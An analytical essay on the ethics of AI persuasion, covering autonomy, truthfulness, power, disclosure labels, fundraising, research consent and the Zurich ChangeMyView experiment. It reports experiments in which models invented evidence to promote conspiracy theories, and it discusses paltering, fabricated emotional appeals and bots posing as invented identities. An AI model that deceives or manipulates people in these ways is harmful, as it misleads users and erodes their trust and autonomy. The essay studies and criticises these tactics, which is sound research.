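Legal bans and safety thresholds deal with the most harmful uses of persuasion. A chatbot that talks someone into a small donation or a new opinion usually breaks no law, but people disagree about whether it wrongs anyone. Most arguments about this have at least one premise that experiments can test.

### Autonomy

The argument from autonomy goes roughly like this:

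1. People are entitled to form their opinions by their own judgment.
2. AI persuaders change opinions in ways that people's own judgment doesn't control.
3. AI persuaders therefore wrong the people they persuade, even when the new opinions are correct.

Few people reject the first premise, so the dispute is mostly about the second. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which reports Google DeepMind's study, describes rational persuasion as succeeding only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly requires that the arguments be honest and that the person authentically endorse the new belief.

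Defenders of AI persuasion can reply that models persuade largely by supplying information. Someone who changes their mind about a policy after learning facts about it is using their judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed.

A counterargument is that nobody can check information as fast as the AI supplies it. In the comparison with human experts, the AI made a claim about every 23 seconds, and participants also had to type their own messages in that time. In some of the conspiracy theory experiments described below, models wrote about 2,580 words in conversations that typically lasted under ten minutes. Reading that much takes nearly 11 minutes at a normal speed of around 240 words a minute, so many participants presumably skimmed.

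If people had accepted the AI's claims without much thought, one might expect their new opinions to fade faster than opinions formed by talking to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues saw no sign of this when they followed up months later, but too little of either effect remained by then for the comparison to be conclusive.

Expecting people to check a model's claims may also be too demanding. People rarely check what they read in a newspaper or hear from a doctor, and we don't usually say that this undermines their judgment, because they have some reason to trust the source. But a model instructed to win an argument is a different sort of source, and people may trust it more than they should. How much this matters depends on whether its claims are true.

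### Truth

True claims usually have better evidence behind them, so one might hope that persuasion by facts favours the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, meaning they rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model was then randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true.

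| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | Share of its claims that were false when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
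| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The models had explicit permission to invent evidence in every row except the third. With that permission, GPT-4o raised belief about as much as it lowered it. In the first experiment, participants also rated its arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory, and their trust in AI rose slightly more. Large changes in belief were somewhat more common towards the truth. Belief moved at least 40 points in the intended direction for 16% of people when the model argued against the theory, and for 7% when it argued for it.

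The experiments had no control group. The 25.7-point gap between the two directions in the first row is still solid, because participants were randomly assigned to a direction, but the claim that the two effects were equal is less certain. If ratings would have risen by 2 points anyway, the real effects were 11.6 points up and 14.1 points down. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because earlier work with this method had found almost no change in the control group. *Science* has flagged one of those earlier papers over an inconsistency between the manuscript and its analysis code, though a reanalysis gave similar results, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

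In the third experiment, GPT-4o was instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. This cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two thirds, while it remained roughly as good at arguing against them. The groups compared were recruited separately, and participants in the third experiment were about 11 years younger on average. But age didn't reliably predict how much people's beliefs changed, so the age difference probably doesn't explain the drop.

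Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to the 15% of conversations in which the model failed to promote the theory and often argued against it. Their figures suggest that these failures explain less than half of the drop. When the model did promote the theory as instructed, its effect was still only 64% of the standard model's, or about 7.6 points, which accounts for roughly 4.3 of the 7.3 points lost.

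An effect of 7.6 points from mostly true claims is still substantial. A model can mislead people by choosing true statements that suggest a false conclusion, a practice called paltering. For instance, a chatbot claiming that aircraft trails contain secret chemicals could truthfully mention that the US Army released a chemical over American cities in tests in the 1950s. Among the three newer models in the table, the one that lied least when promoting theories raised belief the most. The models differ in many other ways, but these results show no sign that lying more makes a model more persuasive. Requiring every claim to be accurate is therefore a useful safeguard, but it does not stop a model from misleading people with true statements.

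The fourth experiment also tested GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief in them fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build models that resist such instructions, though the other three show that many models don't.

People can't be relied on to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. They do seem to give less weight to the falsehoods they notice, but they notice few of them. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate with how strongly people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation was 0.05, so inaccuracy explained about a quarter of one percent of the variation in that feeling. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with opinion change as accurate ones. In the quiz experiment with Claude, people who saw through a false argument followed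 it less afterwards.

Participants appear to be more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. After a model argued against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After a model argued for it, the proportion rose by at most 8.8 points, which wasn't statistically significant. If this holds for real posts, private belief in a false theory could spread more easily than public support for it.

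### Power

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate power. The more familiar is that whoever can pay for the best models gains influence. Corporations, political campaigns and governments already spend heavily on persuasion, and they could now replace the professionals they employ with AI in text conversations.

The reply is that AI makes good advocacy cheap. A small charity that could never pay canvassers £140 an hour, as the researchers did, could probably afford a chatbot. This is a strong reply about skill, but the charity would still have to reach donors. Suppose a chatbot raises an extra 20p from everyone it talks to. A large charity with 100,000 people on its mailing list gains £20,000, and a small one with 1,000 gains £200. The gap between their incomes grows by £19,800, even though the small charity now argues as well as the large one.

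Even if everyone has equal access to AI models, the companies that build them still decide which positions the models promote. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. They chose basic income as the topic of their stealth experiment partly because AI developers have a plausible interest in it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a non-profit that studies basic income as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

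Small charities that use AI for cheap advocacy would still depend on the same few suppliers, so their access to it does not answer this version of the argument. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories is arguably a good use of a supplier's power over what its model will argue for, but a company with that power could also stop its model from arguing for a tax on AI companies. Models that anyone can download and modify weaken this control, but they also make it easier to remove safeguards, including the ones that favour accuracy.

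Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the suppliers, because they think a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, and open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away. People noticed the Grok episode, which fits this argument. The argument is less reassuring about slight biases, which are harder to notice but could still matter across hundreds of millions of users.

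### Disclosure

The sentence "I'm a nurse, and I've seen what this does to patients" gives the reader some evidence if a person writes it, but none if a chatbot does, because the chatbot isn't a nurse and hasn't seen any patients. A statistic is as reliable as its source, whoever passes it on. Telling people that the persuader is a machine therefore matters most when a message depends on experience or credentials.

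Some supporters of labelling AI-written messages also hope that labels will make the messages less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, others were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label.

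The messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100 on average, and 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Compared with no label, the AI label changed the effect by 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0, so the label could have removed at most about a fifth of the messages' influence. Older people were the exception, responding less to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

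This experiment tested one type of label and one type of message. The label described the AI as an expert, which may have offset any distrust. Nearly a third of the people who saw no label already thought AI had written the message. The messages relied on evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals.

The survey by Noels and colleagues includes some contrary results. In one experiment, people judged arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical ones labelled as human. However, this finding concerns perceived persuasiveness, not changes of opinion. Carnegie Mellon University's *DebunkBot Uses AI to Make Belief In Conspiracy Theories Crumble* reports that belief fell in conversations about conspiracy theories whether the model posed as a person or presented itself as AI.

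Labels are therefore a poor defence against persuasion, but they still tell people something they may want to know. A vegetarian wants to know that a soup contains chicken stock even if it tastes the same. Someone might likewise not want to confide in a machine, or spend an evening arguing with one, however good its arguments are. And if a label hardly makes a message less persuasive, an honest campaign has little reason to leave it out.

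People may find it more useful to know what the persuader wants. Warnings about ChatGPT's political bias weakened its influence much more than any label did in the Gallegos experiment. A notice such as "This assistant has instructions to win your support for the policy" might have a similar effect, though it would need its own test.

A disclosure also has to be where people will see it. In *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025), researchers posted in Reddit communities from accounts whose profiles identified them as research bots. The posts didn't mention this, and the researchers acknowledge that some members may not have realized they were part of a study.

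### Good causes

*The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) notes that persuasion for good ends can still rely on manipulative means. A charity's chatbot could, for instance, raise money for real children by inventing a sick child and a midnight deadline, the same lies a fraudster might tell. The defence of such methods is that the good they do outweighs the wrong, but a good end doesn't by itself answer the objection that donors were deceived.

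The defence also assumes that the charity needs these methods, which is doubtful. The AI that outdid professional canvassers was told to give facts, and telling a model to manipulate people didn't detectably increase donations in the DeepMind study.

A lie can raise more money at first and still not be worth telling. Suppose 40 of every 100 people give £10 after an honest appeal, and 50 do after an appeal with a false deadline. The lie raises an extra £100, all from ten people who would otherwise have kept their money, and the charity can't tell which ten they are. If five of the other donors find out and stop giving their usual £10 a year, the charity loses the extra £100 within two years.

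Pressure therefore mostly harms the donors who least wanted to give, and some of them may not be able to afford the gift. In the £1 experiment, participants could lose only a small bonus, but donations to a real fundraising chatbot have no such limit unless the charity sets one. Other charities may also lose donations, if the gift would have gone to them or if donors become warier of every appeal.

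Pressure without lies is harder to judge. Asking for a series of growing commitments is honest in that it requires no false statements, and it was among the most effective techniques for getting petition signatures. People who care about a cause may be glad of the push. One test is whether donors would stand by their gift a few days later, knowing how the charity had obtained it. A charity could apply this test by writing to new donors afterwards and offering a refund. The charity would then bear the cost of excessive pressure, and the refund rate would show how common such pressure was.

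### Consent and deception in research

Researchers face similar questions, because studying persuasion means trying to persuade people, sometimes of things that aren't true. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* distinguishes deception from incomplete disclosure. Researchers don't have to explain their whole hypothesis in advance, but research rules typically allow deception only in specific circumstances.

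Costello and colleagues deceived people who had agreed to take part. The consent form warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and participants knew that they were talking to AI. Everyone who had talked with a model promoting a conspiracy theory then talked with another model that corrected the false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level.

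The debriefing worked about as well as one can, but it may not have reversed every effect. Promoting one theory also slightly raised belief in others that the conversation hadn't mentioned. The final rating covered only the theory discussed, so it can't show whether the correction reversed that increase too.

Velez and colleagues did not tell participants that the chatbot would argue against their views on basic income. The participants had agreed to use a chatbot for a study and knew that they might encounter persuasive material.

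Some field experiments proceed without participants' consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026), automated accounts gave awards to Reddit users. The bots' profiles stated their purpose, and the researchers planned to explain the experiment in a public post afterwards. The lack of consent is easier to defend here because an unexpected award is a minor intrusion.

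### The Zurich experiment

The University of Zurich's experiment on ChangeMyView seriously deceived the forum's users and did not obtain their consent. Between November 2024 and March 2025, more than 30 accounts posted about 1,500 AI-written comments on the forum, whose rules ban undisclosed AI. For some comments, one model inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and another used these inferences to tailor the argument.

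The invented identities included a rape victim and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used a model to label 1,532 of the comments and found a first-person claim to some identity in 42.9% of them.

The university's ethics committee reviewed a research proposal in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. The advice wasn't binding. The researchers later switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

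The researchers contacted the forum's moderators only after the experiment had ended. They defended the experiment by saying that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules, that users of this forum ask for arguments against their views, and that a member of the team had checked every comment for harm. The Atlantic's *'The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen'* (2025) also quotes them as arguing that "an unaware setting was necessary" to learn how people respond to hidden persuaders.

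In *META*, a post to the forum's users, the CMV Mod Team (2025) rejected this. The moderators said that they would have refused permission, that people don't come to the forum to be experimented on, and that the study showed nothing new. They also argued that such experiments harm communities as well as individuals. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members could still trust that they weren't talking to bots.

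The moderators have the stronger argument on most of these points. Someone who invites strangers to argue with them hasn't agreed to hear from a model posing as a rape victim, or to let a model guess their ethnicity. Checking each comment for harmful content doesn't address either complaint, or the damage to trust, which comes from the experiment as a whole and affects people who never read the comments.

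The Zurich researchers' best argument is that they needed to run their study without consent. People who have agreed to a study may be more guarded than people who haven't, so even the stealth experiment can't fully show how an unsuspecting public would react. But participants in that experiment gave consent and could still be exposed to hidden persuasion for eight weeks, which suggests that researchers can learn a good deal without going as far as the Zurich team did. And if asking permission would have prevented the study because the community would have refused, that is a reason not to run it.

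The study's scientific benefit was also too small to support the defence. Pursuit's *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’* criticises the study for not controlling for bots, trolls and deleted posts. The false identities also make it unclear how much of the persuasive effect came from the arguments themselves.

### Publishing the results

The moderators asked the university to prevent publication. It replied that it had no power to do so, and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the insights were important and the risks minimal. The university was considering only this study, while the moderators were concerned about future ones, because researchers have less reason to follow the rules if they can still publish after breaking them.

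The researchers eventually apologised and said they would not publish the results or use the data again. Withholding the results also has a drawback, because the draft figures still circulate and other scientists can't check them properly.

Even ethical research might help people misuse AI persuasion, and how much it helps them depends on what researchers release. The finding that facts persuade people is already well known, and publishing it also helps honest campaigners. Transcripts labelled with how much each person's opinion changed are more dangerous, because developers can use them to make a model more persuasive, as "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" did.

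Researchers differ in how much of their material they release. Hackenburg and colleagues published all the code and replication materials for the levers study. For the comparison with human experts, they released the analysis code and 24 example conversations but withheld the other transcripts, partly because these contain personal data and partly because they could be used to train persuasive models. Costello and colleagues let anyone browse the conversations from their first experiment.

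Withholding transcripts makes it harder for other researchers to check a study or build tools that detect manipulation. It also does little to restrain large AI companies, which can run similar experiments on their own users. Releasing summary measures to everyone and full transcripts only to vetted researchers seems a reasonable compromise, though someone would have to decide which researchers qualify.
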